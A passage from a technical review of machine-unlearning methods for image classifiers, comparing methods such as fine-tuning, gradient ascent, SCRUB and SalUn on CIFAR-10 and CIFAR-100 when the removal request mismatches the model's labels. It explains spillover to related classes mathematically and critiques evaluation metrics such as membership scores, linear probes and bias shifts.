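| Random labelling | 1.54 | 30.37 | 25.06 | 31.55 | 48.25 | 98.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.67 | 45.41 | 21.23 | 6.56 | 6.49 | 86.91 |
| Boundary Shrink | 14.74 | 59.75 | 25.36 | 25.88 | 14.05 | 53.28 |
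| L1-sparse | 2.50 | 4.14 | 27.21 | 48.51 | 92.25 | 95.01 |
| SalUn | 5.39 | 41.55 | 27.40 | 27.12 | 16.31 | 92.91 |
| Influence unlearning | 13.39 | 43.36 | 36.66 | 8.39 | 15.84 | 85.89 |
| SCRUB (2024 figures) | 67.09 | 51.63 | 63.62 | 63.06 | 48.62 | 27.86 |

The order of methods again almost reverses between model mismatch and data mismatch, with a correlation of −0.89 when SCRUB is excluded. Between all matched and model mismatch, however, the correlation is 0.75, and none of the seven methods moves by more than two places. The evidence that model mismatch scrambles the order therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-100.

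The distances between methods change much more than their order. In the all-matched case, fine-tuning, random labelling, gradient ascent and L1-sparse unlearning all have Gaps below 3, so any of them is a reasonable choice. Under model mismatch, fine-tuning and L1-sparse unlearning stay near 5, while every other method is at 30 or above. These two also take the top two places on CIFAR-100 and are the only two of the seven that never use the forget data. The split between these two methods and the other five is a more robust result than either correlation.

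Some of the damage is also easier to see on CIFAR-10, because the siblings (trucks) make up one of nine retained classes instead of three of 98. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on trucks to about 13% and retain accuracy to 86.91%. Boundary Shrink reduced retain accuracy further, to 53.28%. Trucks alone can't explain that drop, since misclassifying all of them would lower retain accuracy by only about 11 points.

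Unlike the other methods, SalUn learned to separate automobiles from trucks even though they share a label. Its model recognised 16.31% of the automobiles, but the two sets of scores imply that it still recognised about 95% of the trucks. Measured against the retrained reference, this is serious over-forgetting, and SalUn's Gap is eight times that of fine-tuning. A requester who wanted the model to stop recognising automobiles would probably still prefer SalUn's model. On CIFAR-100, SalUn did not separate the classes this way. Accuracy was about 75% on the boys and girls and 82% on their sibling classes, and accuracy on retained pictures in general had fallen to about 80%.

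Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the CIFAR-100 experiment on two other networks. Under model mismatch, fine-tuning, random labelling and gradient ascent kept their order. Fine-tuning had a Gap of 6.89 with VGG-19 and 8.29 with WideResNet, random labelling had 23.71 and 20.95, and gradient ascent had 45.13 and 43.71.

They also tested the three methods on less complete requests. In one, the requester wants boys and girls removed from a superclass model but supplies only one of the two classes. Fine-tuning had a Gap of 3.72 and gradient ascent had a Gap of 34.79. In another, the requester supplies one class and wants all people removed. Gradient ascent had a Gap of 5.59 and fine-tuning had a Gap of 46.77. The order of these two methods therefore still reverses when the forget data contain only one class.

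The ranking by speed is the only one that hardly changes with the request. On CIFAR-100, in every case, fine-tuning took about a tenth as long as retraining, and gradient ascent took less than 1/500 as long.

### SCRUB's two sets of results

In the 2024 preprint, SCRUB had the lowest Gap of the eight methods for ordinary class removal on CIFAR-100 and by far the highest under model mismatch. The superclass model lost accuracy on the retained data as well as on boys and girls. Its mean retain accuracy was 13.64%, where random guessing among 20 labels would give about 5%. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB collapsed in all four cases, including the ordinary removal of automobiles.

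That last result gave reason for doubt even in 2024, because SCRUB had kept nearly all its accuracy on the retained data when Kurmanji and colleagues removed a CIFAR-10 class from the same kind of network.

The newer figures come from an online summary of the 2026 conference paper by Zhu and colleagues. The table shows them beside the preprint's main results, which come from single runs and so differ slightly from the averages above.

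| Gap of SCRUB | CIFAR-10, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | CIFAR-100, 2024 | CIFAR-100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 67.09 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Model mismatch | 51.63 | 3.61 | 79.29 | 2.45 |
| Target mismatch | 62.62 | 25.53 | 29.90 | 29.90 |
| Data mismatch | 62.35 | 46.76 | 39.29 | 45.54 |

Six of the eight scores changed, and these are the six for which the preprint showed a retain accuracy below 30%. The other two, from runs that kept nearly all of the retained data, are the same in both versions, as are all the scores the summary lists for gradient ascent and SalUn. The summary gives no reason for the change, and the example commands in the released code don't include one for SCRUB.

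If the newer figures are right, SCRUB goes from worst to best under model mismatch on CIFAR-100. Its Gap is lower than fine-tuning's on both datasets; fine-tuning had 5.33 on CIFAR-10 and 4.58 on CIFAR-100 in the preprint's main results. According to the same summary, Zhu and colleagues also scored the removed and kept classes within the superclasses separately, and SCRUB's Gap on CIFAR-100 was 2.65, against 47.38 for gradient ascent. SCRUB's good score therefore doesn't seem to come with damage to the baby, man and woman classes. Under data mismatch, SCRUB is near the bottom, like fine-tuning and L1-sparse unlearning.

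In the old, now obsolete scores, the collapsed CIFAR-100 model had a mean Gap of 36.83 under data mismatch, better than fine-tuning's 43.25, even though it misclassified about 86% of the retained pictures. It ranked ahead of the working fine-tuned model because it also misclassified every picture of a person, matching the reference accuracy of zero.

The rankings also depend on which of the two versions is used. On CIFAR-100 with SCRUB included, the correlation between the all-matched and model-mismatch orders is −0.21 with the 2024 figures and 0.45 with the 2026 figures. The correlation between the model-mismatch and data-mismatch orders is −0.74 with the 2024 figures and −0.93 with the 2026 figures.

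## Why does the order change?

When the target concept changes from "boy" and "girl" to "people", gradient ascent moves from last place to first and fine-tuning drops towards the bottom, although each method produces the same model as before. Most of this happens because an update that changes a neural network's prediction for one picture also changes its predictions for others, by an amount that depends on their features and labels.

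### One step of gradient ascent

Write g_f for the gradient of the loss on a forget example, and g_x for the gradient of the loss on some other example x. One step of gradient ascent changes the weights from θ to θ + η · g_f. If the step size η is small, the loss on x changes by

Δℓ_x ≈ η · (g_x · g_f)

The dot between the gradients is the inner product, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step raises the loss on x along with the loss on the forget example, but if they are perpendicular, the loss on x barely changes.

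For the classifier head, the inner product takes a simple form. The head gives label k the score w_k · h, where h is the picture's list of features and w_k is a list of weights. Let e be the picture's prediction error, which is the model's probability for each label, minus 1 for the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_k is then e_k · h, and

Δℓ_x ≈ η · (h_x · h_f) · (e_x · e_f)

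So the change in loss is the feature overlap times the error overlap. If two pictures have the same label, their error overlap is positive, because both errors are negative on that label and positive on all the others. ResNet-18's features are never negative, so the feature overlap isn't either. The change that ascent on one picture of a boy makes to the head can therefore never lower the loss on another picture labelled "people".

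Suppose a model has only two labels, "people" and "vehicles", and two features. It classifies a boy, a man and a tractor correctly, each with probability 0.9. The boy is the forget example.

| | Features | Feature overlap with the boy | Error overlap with the boy | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | (1, 0.2) | 1.04 | 0.02 | +0.0208η |
| Man | (0.95, 0.3) | 1.01 | 0.02 | +0.0202η |
| Tractor | (0, 1) | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.004η |

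The boy and the man both have an error of (−0.1, 0.1), so their error overlap is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The tractor's error has the opposite signs. One step therefore makes the model forget the man almost as fast as the boy, and makes it slightly more confident about the tractor.

When only the weights w_k change, the calculation extends to any number of steps. By the time the boy's probability of "people" has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, the man's has fallen to about 0.11 and the tractor's probability of "vehicles" has risen to about 0.95. Gradient ascent had a similar effect on the CIFAR-100 superclass model, which then recognised about 8% of the boys and girls and 6% of the babies, men and women.

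*Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) points out that an update perpendicular to the gradients of the retained data leaves the loss on that data unchanged, to a first approximation. In the example, an engineer could try to avoid affecting the man by removing the part of the boy's gradient that lies along the man's, but the remaining update would raise the boy's loss only about 1% as fast as the full gradient does.

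The approximation covers only one small step and leaves out the terms that the layers before the head add to the inner product. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) proves that if a model fits every training example perfectly, all the loss gradients are zero, so a method that relies on them can change the model only by adding noise. Real classifiers come close to a perfect fit but still have small errors, which grow as ascent proceeds.

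### What separate labels change

Now the boy and the man have separate labels, but their features do not change. Each of the three pictures gets probability 0.9 for its own label and 0.05 for each of the other two. The error overlap between the boy and the man becomes −0.0075, so an ascent step raises the boy's loss by 0.0156η and lowers the man's by 0.0076η. The man's loss falls because some of the probability that "boy" loses goes to "man", his correct label.

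Training with fine labels also pushes a model to give boys and men different features, since it has to tell them apart. If the man's features were (0.3, 0.9), the feature overlap would drop from 1.01 to 0.48, and the link between the two pictures would be about half as strong. Plots by Zhu and colleagues show boys and girls closely mixed with the other people in the superclass model's features, and less so in the 100-label model's.

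Real networks only partly follow the calculation for the head. When gradient ascent removed "boy" and "girl" from the 100-label model, accuracy on babies, men and women fell to about 36%, although the first step should have lowered their loss. Later steps may explain the drop. If the model starts to label boys "baby", the score for "baby" rises for everyone who looks similar, and the model labels some men "baby" too. Ascent also changes the features. Zhu and colleagues blocked the gradient at different layers in a test of their own method and found that unlearning distorted the features mostly in the deeper layers, nearer to the output.

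### Representation gravity

Zhu and colleagues call this joint movement "representation gravity". They ran gradient ascent on both models and tracked the loss on the forget data, the related classes and everything else. The closer a group's features were to the centre of the forget data, the more its loss moved with the loss on the forget data.

In their 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues turn this into two propositions. The first is that some examples of the target concept that lie farther from the centre than any forget example have a change in loss that differs from the average change on the forget data by more than a constant ζ₁. The second is that for nearby examples with the same label, the difference stays below a constant ζ₂. They describe both as "empirically demonstrated" and do not prove them. They also put no limit on the constants, so the second proposition holds for any finite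 set of pictures with finite losses if ζ₂ is large enough. The propositions are better read as a description of the plots.

The 2026 conference version has a theorem, which an online summary of the Zhu and colleagues paper reproduces. For ascent on a group of examples s₁, it limits how far the loss on s₁ can pull away from the loss on another group s₂ in one step:

new difference ≤ old difference + η · λ · C · D · ‖∇L₁‖ + (terms of order η²)

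D is the average distance between the two groups' features, and ‖∇L₁‖ is the length of the gradient of the loss on s₁. The factor λ measures how strongly the features respond to the weights, and C limits how sharply the loss can change with the features. If D is small, the losses must stay close together. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a large D doesn't show that the losses move apart or that they stay still.

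The bound as summarised also leaves out labels, which affect the spillover. In the example with three labels, the boy and the man had nearly the same features, yet the loss rose for one and fell for the other. Feature distance alone can therefore predict the spillover only among pictures with the same label. The relevant pictures share a label under model mismatch, so the theorem suits that case best.

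### What each family does to the siblings

Gradient ascent lowers the score for "people" on images of boys and girls, and also on images of babies, men and women. This spillover is damage under model mismatch, but it helps under data mismatch, where the forget data include only part of what the model should forget.

Relabelling changes the model more than ascent does at the start. If an engineer trains the model to label the boy a vehicle, the error on the boy is (0.9, −0.9), nine times as large as under the true label. The first step then raises the man's loss by about 0.18η, compared with 0.02η for ascent. The updates shrink as the model learns the wrong label, whereas they grow under ascent. Boundary Shrink relabels the forget data and trains on nothing else, which is consistent with the damage it does to the siblings.

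Random labelling did almost no harm to the siblings in the same comparison, probably because it also trained on the retained data. On the superclass model it ran for 4.93 minutes, about as long as fine-tuning (4.86), while Boundary Shrink took 0.89. When training also preserves the siblings' labels, the model has to learn each false label separately while similar pictures keep training it towards the true one. That would leave many pictures of boys and girls still labelled "people" but with low confidence, which would produce the very high membership score that Zhu and colleagues measured.

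Fine-tuning and L1-sparse unlearning change the loss in the opposite direction because they take descent steps on the retained data. A descent step on the man lowers the boy's loss by 0.0202η, about as much as it lowers the man's own. As long as babies, men and women remain in the training data, these steps continue to train the model to classify boys as people, which is correct under model mismatch but wrong under data mismatch.

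With separate labels, the sign flips again, and a descent step on the man raises the boy's loss by 0.0076η. This happens because the step moves probability from "boy" to "man" for everyone who looks like the man. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model forget "boy" even when the fine-tuning data contains no boys.

NegGrad+ and SCRUB push in both directions, and in the two-label example an ascent step on the boy and an equal descent step on the man nearly cancel. Small changes in the balance then matter a lot. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked this out exactly for linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. They study a method that minimises the loss on the retained data minus ρ times the loss on the forget data. Its predictions on the retained data differ from those of the retrained model by

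(ρ/n) · K_rf · (I − (ρ/n) · K_ff)⁻¹ · e_f

Here n is the number of training examples, and e_f lists the retrained model's errors on the forget data. K_rf, called retain cross-leverage, measures how much the features of retained and forget examples overlap, adjusted for how tightly the retained data constrain the weights. K_ff is the same measure among the forget examples, and the inverse amplifies the errors.

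In the simplest case every person has the same single feature, nothing else shares it, and regularisation is negligible. With N siblings and m forget examples, the formula then reduces to

ρ · m / (N − ρ · m) · (average error on the forget data)

CIFAR-100 has 1,500 training pictures of babies, men and women and 1,000 of boys and girls. With ρ at 0.1, the predictions for all people shift by about 7% of the average error. With ρ at 1, they shift by twice the average error, and at 1.5 the method has no solution. For networks the formula is only a local approximation, but such a sharp threshold could explain why SCRUB scored so badly in one version of Zhu and colleagues' experiments and so well in the other.

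Influence unlearning relies on the Hessian to hold the siblings in place, so with a crude Hessian its update spreads much as ascent does.

### Spillover in other classes

If this account is right, the same pattern should appear in other classes and networks. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* is a good test because it reports accuracy on the siblings separately. The table gives training accuracy in percent for three requests. The aquarium fish request uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 superclasses, and the dog request uses a Vision Transformer that labels dogs "mammals". The portraits are a subgroup, defined by age and eyeglasses, of one class in a set of celebrity photographs. Before unlearning, accuracy was about 99% or higher for every group.

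| | Forget data | Siblings | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish, gradient ascent | 70.53 | 72.75 | 91.33 |
| Aquarium fish, fine-tuning | 76.67 | 99.47 | 99.47 |
| Dogs, gradient ascent | 1.18 | 17.38 | 84.25 |
| Dogs, fine-tuning | 90.72 | 99.69 | 99.57 |
| Portraits, gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 97.46 |
| Portraits, fine-tuning | 69.23 | 89.97 | 91.57 |

Ascent on the aquarium fish lowered accuracy by 29 points on those images and by 27 on the other fish. Accuracy on the portraits and the rest of their class fell to zero. Accuracy fell somewhat further on dogs than on the other mammals, as one would expect if some mammals look less like dogs than others. The unrelated classes also lost up to 16 points, which the two-label example doesn't predict, so a shared label evidently doesn't explain all of the damage.

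In the same work, the researchers also tested the reverse effect. They first made the model fail on the aquarium fish, then trained it on the four other kinds of fish to repair the damage. They adjusted each update to keep the average loss on the aquarium fish constant, but accuracy on those fish still rose. Training on the other kinds lowered the loss on the aquarium fish that resembled them, while the loss on the less similar ones rose and kept the average unchanged. Without an extra penalty to prevent this, the model ended up recognising 18.87% of the fish it was supposed to have forgotten.

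### Entanglement and memorisation

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested closeness in the features without any mismatch of labels. They define an entanglement score:

ES = (spread of retained features + spread of forget features) / ( ½ · (d_R² + d_F²) )

The spread is the average squared distance of a set's features from their own mean, and d_R and d_F are the distances from the two sets' means to the mean of all the training data. A high score means the sets have a large spread and their means are close together.

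The researchers sorted the training examples by distance from the overall mean and took forget sets of 3,000 examples each from different parts of the list. These sets had scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100. They repeated the experiment with two networks on TinyImageNet, running each method three times, or six for relabelling methods because their results varied more. They compared the models with the reference using a version of Tug-of-War that takes plain differences in accuracy.

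Every method did worse on the highly entangled sets than on the least entangled ones, and random labelling and SalUn did very badly. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues suggest that when a relabelling method trains the model to put a forget picture in a wrong class, the model's predictions for neighbouring retained pictures shift towards that class too. This is a hypothesis, but it agrees with the large first step in the calculation above.

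Their score would not detect model mismatch, though, because it compares the forget data with all the retained data at once. If each superclass formed a tight cluster, with all the clusters at the same distance from the overall mean, boys and girls would score about 2. That is far below the scores of even the least entangled sets in the experiment, although the model could hardly tell boys and girls from men and women. A class with its own label would score about the same. The experiment supports the idea that damage spreads between neighbours, but predicting that damage under model mismatch requires measuring the forget data's overlap with its siblings alone.

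Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues also examined memorisation. The memorisation score of an example, a measure they take from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman, is

mem = Pr[correct, if the example was in the training data] − Pr[correct, if it was not]

where the probability is over repeated training runs. If 95% of the models trained with a picture classify it correctly and 30% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.65. Atypical and mislabelled pictures tend to have high scores. For most of the methods they tested, forget sets with low scores were easier to unlearn. The reason is almost arithmetical: if the model would have got a picture right anyway, the original model already behaves like the reference and there is little to change.

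The same subtraction is useful for whole classes, although there it measures general learning more than memorisation of single pictures. For boys and girls, the difference is about 12 points if the label is "people", assuming the original model gets nearly all of them right. It is about 100 points if they have their own labels. Model mismatch therefore makes this request easy in one sense, because the model needs to change little, but also easy to overdo. The model learns little about rockets from the other classes in their superclass, so the difference for rockets is 69 points even under a superclass label.

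### Single examples

*Position* studies how difficult each training example is to unlearn with gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn on three datasets. For each example, the researchers measured how far accuracy on other data had to fall before the model changed its answer on that example. This measure of spillover tracked the success of unlearning for all four methods, partly because their measure of success also counts damage to test performance.

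The paper concludes that the factors behind difficulty depend on the model and its data, not on the method, but its plots only partly support this. The distance the weights had to move correlated with difficulty for three methods but not for SalUn, which changes only selected weights. The number of epochs had a noisy relation to difficulty for gradient ascent and NegGrad+, and none for SCRUB or SalUn.

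They left fine-tuning out because earlier studies had found that it does poorly at forgetting individual examples, especially when the retained data contains many similar ones. This is the same sibling effect, except that the siblings here are pictures of the same class. It also explains why fine-tuning kept nearly everything the model had memorised in the random-forgetting test on CIFAR-100.

### Why ordinary class removal can be easy

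A class that has its own label is the other extreme. Khalil and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model on everything except trucks and looked at how it then classified the truck pictures. The figures are percentages of the removed truck pictures.

| | Truck | Automobile | Airplane | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 69.32 | 13.47 | 12.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 70.29 | 12.38 | 13.12 |

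Plain fine-tuning matched the reference's mistakes as well as its zero accuracy on the trucks, with an average difference of 0.65 points. Khalil and colleagues attribute this to low entanglement between the trucks and the retained data, and call class removal a simpler task than random forgetting. The two tasks are hard to compare on these figures alone, because fine-tuning's average difference was even lower after random forgetting, at 0.32 points. The reference for random forgetting still recognises 97% of the trucks, so a method can come close to it by changing very little.

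Low entanglement may also be only part of the explanation. Trucks resemble automobiles, as the reference model's mistakes show, but the two classes have different labels. Training on automobiles therefore moves the model's predictions for similar pictures away from "truck" and towards "automobile", which helps it forget trucks in the right way. If the two classes shared a label, as in the CIFAR-10 superclass model, training on automobiles would instead help the model keep that label for trucks.

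Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, found a related difference inside the network. They measured how well the few directions that best describe the retained pictures' features also describe the forget data. In the original model, these directions fit both sets about equally well. In a model retrained without the class, the directions fit the forget data much worse. The separation was weaker when the forget data were individual examples whose classes stayed in the training set. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the forget and retained data overlapping in meaning and class membership. Boys and girls overlap with the other people in both ways when the only label is "people".

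## How much of the ranking comes from the metrics and the tuning?

Fine-tuning and L1-sparse unlearning rank highest under model mismatch, but the ranking depends partly on how researchers score the methods and which settings they choose. The evidence on scoring comes from tests of model mismatch. The tests of the model's internals, the study of model size and the comparisons by other groups used requests that match the model's labels, so they are only indirect evidence about mismatch.

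### The Gap without the membership score

The Gap averages three accuracies and the membership score. The table below shows how the model-mismatch results of Zhu and colleagues change without the membership score. This version averages only the differences in forget, retain and test accuracy, calculated from the mean accuracies.

| | CIFAR-100, full Gap | CIFAR-100, accuracies only | CIFAR-10, full Gap | CIFAR-10, accuracies only |
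|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6.34 | 3.71 | 5.06 | 3.36 |
| L1-sparse | 7.84 | 6.08 | 4.14 | 4.43 |
| SalUn | 19.71 | 13.00 | 41.55 | 29.18 |
| Random labelling | 20.75 | 1.64 | 30.37 | 14.65 |
| Influence unlearning | 27.08 | 16.95 | 43.36 | 33.48 |
| Boundary Shrink | 36.27 | 25.30 | 59.75 | 54.89 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.18 | 28.39 | 45.41 | 35.94 |

On CIFAR-100, random labelling moves from fourth place to first. Its score of 1.64 is too favourable, though, because the errors in forget accuracy from its two runs nearly cancel in the mean. When each run is scored separately, random labelling gets 4.06 and 3.15 (average 3.60) and fine-tuning gets 2.95 and 4.48 (average 3.71), so the two methods tie. L1-sparse unlearning averages 7.37 by this scoring and stays third.

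On CIFAR-10, random labelling is third by either score because its forget accuracy is about 40 points too low. The only change in the ranking there is that fine-tuning overtakes L1-sparse unlearning. The other four methods keep their order on both datasets, and all four have large errors even when only accuracy is counted. The membership score therefore affects which method comes first, but it doesn't explain why gradient ascent or Boundary Shrink does so badly.

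In ordinary class removal on CIFAR-100, leaving out the membership score does not change the order of these seven methods. They all score above 99% on it, and the reference scores 100%.

### Why wrong labels upset the membership test

Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, whereas the membership test depends on the correct label's probability. If the model gives the correct label of a forget picture a low probability, the test therefore classifies the picture as "not in training", even if the model still labels it correctly.

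Random labelling can produce such pictures. Suppose the superclass model can't tell boys and girls from babies, men and women at all, and training gives every picture equal weight. Of the 2,500 training pictures of people, 1,500 keep the label "people" and 1,000 get random labels from the other 19 superclasses. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match these proportions, so the model gives "people" a probability of 0.6 and each other superclass about 0.02. It still labels every boy and girl correctly, but with much less confidence than on most training pictures, where its confidence is nearly perfect.

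A real network can partly distinguish the groups, and memorises some of the wrong labels. But the calculation shows how a model can label 87% of the boys and girls "people" while the membership test classifies 98% of them as unseen.

For a privacy request, this uncertainty is mostly a fault in the method rather than the test, because the reference model is confident about most of these images of boys and girls, and the difference could reveal whom the request covered. If the requester cares only about the model's label, the three accuracies are enough, and on CIFAR-100 random labelling is about as good as fine-tuning.

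### The model that nobody changed

Under model mismatch, the original model already behaves much like the reference. By the earlier estimate, its Gap on CIFAR-100 is about 9.7. Zhu and colleagues don't include the original model in their tables, so this figure remains an estimate, and it is sensitive to the assumptions behind it.

The Gap of 9.7 assumes that the model and the membership test make no mistakes on the training pictures. If the model instead gets 98.5% of both the forget and the retained data right, and the test misses 5% of the boys and girls, the Gap drops to about 7.8, the same as L1-sparse unlearning's 7.84. So we can't tell from the published numbers whether L1-sparse unlearning did better than leaving the model alone.

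The closest published substitute is one of the fine-tuning runs, which barely changed the model's behaviour. It had a forget accuracy of 98.22%, a membership score of 6.78% and a Gap of 8.11.

On the more generous assumptions, the original model would have a Gap of about 8.3 on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning lowers this to 5.06, a reduction of about 39%, and it lowers the Gap on CIFAR-100 by about 35%. In ordinary class removal on CIFAR-100, where the original model would have a Gap of about 50, fine-tuning lowers it by 97%. A Gap of 6 can therefore mean a great deal of unlearning or very little, depending on the original model's Gap. The other five methods score far worse than the original model on either set of assumptions.

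An unchanged model's score also depends on what the requester wants removed. Foster and colleagues included the original model in their subclass experiments, and by its results a method that does nothing would look excellent at removing the sea and useless at removing rockets.

Random forgetting has the same problem, because a retrained model still recognises most of the removed pictures. For the random tenth of CIFAR-10 that Fan and colleagues removed, an unchanged model would have an estimated Gap of about 4.5. Gradient ascent's 4.12 is only slightly better, and random labelling's 7.15 is worse. Since the original model already exists, adding it to a comparison takes only one more evaluation.

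### Recovering a forgotten class from the features

All the scores so far depend on the model's output. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, examined the features instead. They used a linear probe, which means they froze each unlearned model's feature extractor and trained a new classifier head on the full training set, including the forget data. If the new head can recognise the forgotten class, the features still separate that class from the others.

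The table gives their ResNet-18 results as the percentage of test pictures from the forgotten classes that each model classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 request removed one class. The CIFAR-100 request removed the ten classes that make up two superclasses. This was not model mismatch, because the model had a separate label for each class.

| | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
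|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.98 | 94.02 | 75.88 | 75.90 |
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 77.35 | 0.00 | 60.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.67 | 89.71 | 64.96 | 74.50 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 0.28 | 62.32 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 0.32 | 66.92 |
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 0.00 | 72.08 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 0.06 | 72.66 |

Random labelling and SalUn look perfect when judged by their outputs, but their features still separate the forgotten CIFAR-10 class almost as well as the original model's do. The word "illusion" needs qualifying, though, because a probe reaches 77.35% even on the features of the reference model, which never saw the class but learned features from other images that transfer to it. Only the 15 points above that score indicate incomplete unlearning.

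SCRUB and NegGrad+ look best when methods are judged by how close their probe accuracy is to the reference's. SCRUB is within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100, and NegGrad+ is within about 10 and 1, respectively. Fine-tuning and the two relabelling methods are 11 to 15 points above it. Gao and colleagues instead prefer a probe accuracy below the reference's, which suits a request to remove an ability but not one to remove the influence of data. The probe can also behave oddly on small requests. For a single CIFAR-100 class, it reached 85.20% on the reference but 75.00% on the original model.

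Unlearning can change a classifier's output a lot while changing its features very little. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class bunch tightly around their average, and the head's weights for that label point in the same direction as the average. After unlearning, the weights for the forgotten label no longer point that way, but the features of that class are still tightly bunched. In one run of random labelling on aeroplanes, accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, while probe accuracy stayed high throughout.

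Gao and colleagues then updated only the head and left the features unchanged. Judged by their outputs, most methods did as well as when they updated the whole network. Fine-tuning did much better than before, and its forget accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class fell from 47.67% to zero. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues tied each label's weights to the average features of its class, which kept the head aligned with the features. Random labelling then left forget accuracy at 80.70%, which suggests that most of its apparent success had come from changes to the head.

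This study did not test removing a subclass from a superclass model. A probe for that case would need to learn the fine labels to tell boys from men, and its accuracy would need to match the same probe's accuracy on the reference model's features.

### Forgetting by changing one number

Each label's score in the head includes a constant called the bias, which doesn't depend on the picture:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

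Here h is the list of features, w_k the label's weights and b_k its bias. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested subtracting a large number from the forgotten label's bias and changing nothing else. They call this BiasShift and offer it as a warning about the metrics, not as a method to use.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, subtracting 15 reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.20% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes was 96.14%, compared with 95.67% for the retrained reference. The change took 0.018 seconds, while retraining took 1,972 seconds. On CIFAR-100, BiasShift came closer to the reference's accuracy on the retained classes than fine-tuning, NegGrad+, random labelling, SalUn or SCRUB did.

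The membership score would not detect this change either. Subtracting 15 from the bias lowers a confidence of 0.9999 to about 0.003, so the usual test would classify nearly every forgotten picture as unseen, as it does for the reference. BiasShift should therefore have a very low Gap, even though every feature is intact and anyone could undo the change by adding 15 back. Anyone who can read the head's parameters can also see which label has the unusual bias.

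Ordinary training lowers this bias too. For every picture with another label, gradient descent reduces the absent label's bias by the learning rate times the probability the model gives the absent label. This happens in both retraining and fine-tuning on the retained data, so a low bias alone doesn't prove that the unlearning was superficial, though a very large shift is more suspicious. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) also finds that several existing methods forget largely by shifting the bias of the forgotten class.

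Zheng and colleagues tested only classes that had their own label. A superclass model has no bias for "boy", and a large cut to the bias for "people" would remove babies, men and women as well. A small cut could still mislead the membership test. Subtracting 2 from the bias lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.93, so most of the model's predictions would stay the same, but its training pictures would be harder to identify as training data. In principle, an engineer could adjust the size of the cut until the original model's membership score reached the reference's 25.78%. That would remove the largest part of the original model's Gap without removing anything specific to boys and girls.

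A method can even lower forget accuracy without changing the model. Chakrabarti and Baranwal, who work with superclass models, add a precomputed pattern to each image that the model assigns to the affected superclass. They call this functional forgetting. Because the weights stay the same, a probe on the unaltered images would give the same results as before.

### Does SalUn's mask matter?

SalUn's distinctive step is to choose which weights to update. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested that step on its own in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They compared three versions that started from the same trained ResNet-18 and used the same random-label objective, retained data, learning rate and number of epochs. One updated the half of the weights that SalUn selects, another a random half, and the third all of them. They removed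 each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, with three random seeds, and did the same for ten CIFAR-100 classes.

All three versions had a forget accuracy of zero on CIFAR-10. To see what information about the forgotten class remained in the features, the researchers averaged the features of five pictures from that class. They then checked how many of its other pictures had features closer to this average than to the averages for the other classes. The table gives these as percentages.

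| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained reference | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

The choice of mask made no practical difference on CIFAR-10, where all three versions were about 52 points above the reference. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Habbati and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which confirmed that the versions differed by less than five points, a margin fixed in advance. This measure is not very informative on CIFAR-100, because even an untrained network scores almost as high as the others. A linear probe was steadier there, and the three versions scored within 0.6 points of one another on it.

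Their explanation is that the gradient of the forget loss is already concentrated in a few layers. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of its squared norm lies in the last two blocks of the network and the head before any mask is applied, so any mask that leaves half the weights free changes roughly the same part of the network. SalUn's masks also aren't very specific to the class. The overlap between two masks is the number of weights that both select, divided by the number that either selects. It was 0.397 for masks of two different classes and 0.395 for a mask of one class and a mask calculated from the retained data, compared with an expected 0.333 for two random masks.

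They didn't test requests that go against the model's labels. But if the masks for different labelled classes are this similar, a mask calculated from boys is unlikely to single out weights that the model doesn't also use for men.

The result also suggests that some of the differences between SalUn and random labelling in other comparisons may not come from the mask. In ordinary class removal on CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues report a retain accuracy 19 points lower for SalUn than for random labelling. If the mask matters so little, the gap more likely comes from the learning rate, the treatment of the retained data or other settings.

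### Settings borrowed from another request

Zhu and colleagues ran the existing methods with borrowed settings that were meant for requests that match the labels. For their own method, TARF, they chose a separate gradient ascent strength for model mismatch. On CIFAR-100, they used 0.5 for that case and 0.05 for the other three. TARF therefore had an advantage over the existing methods.

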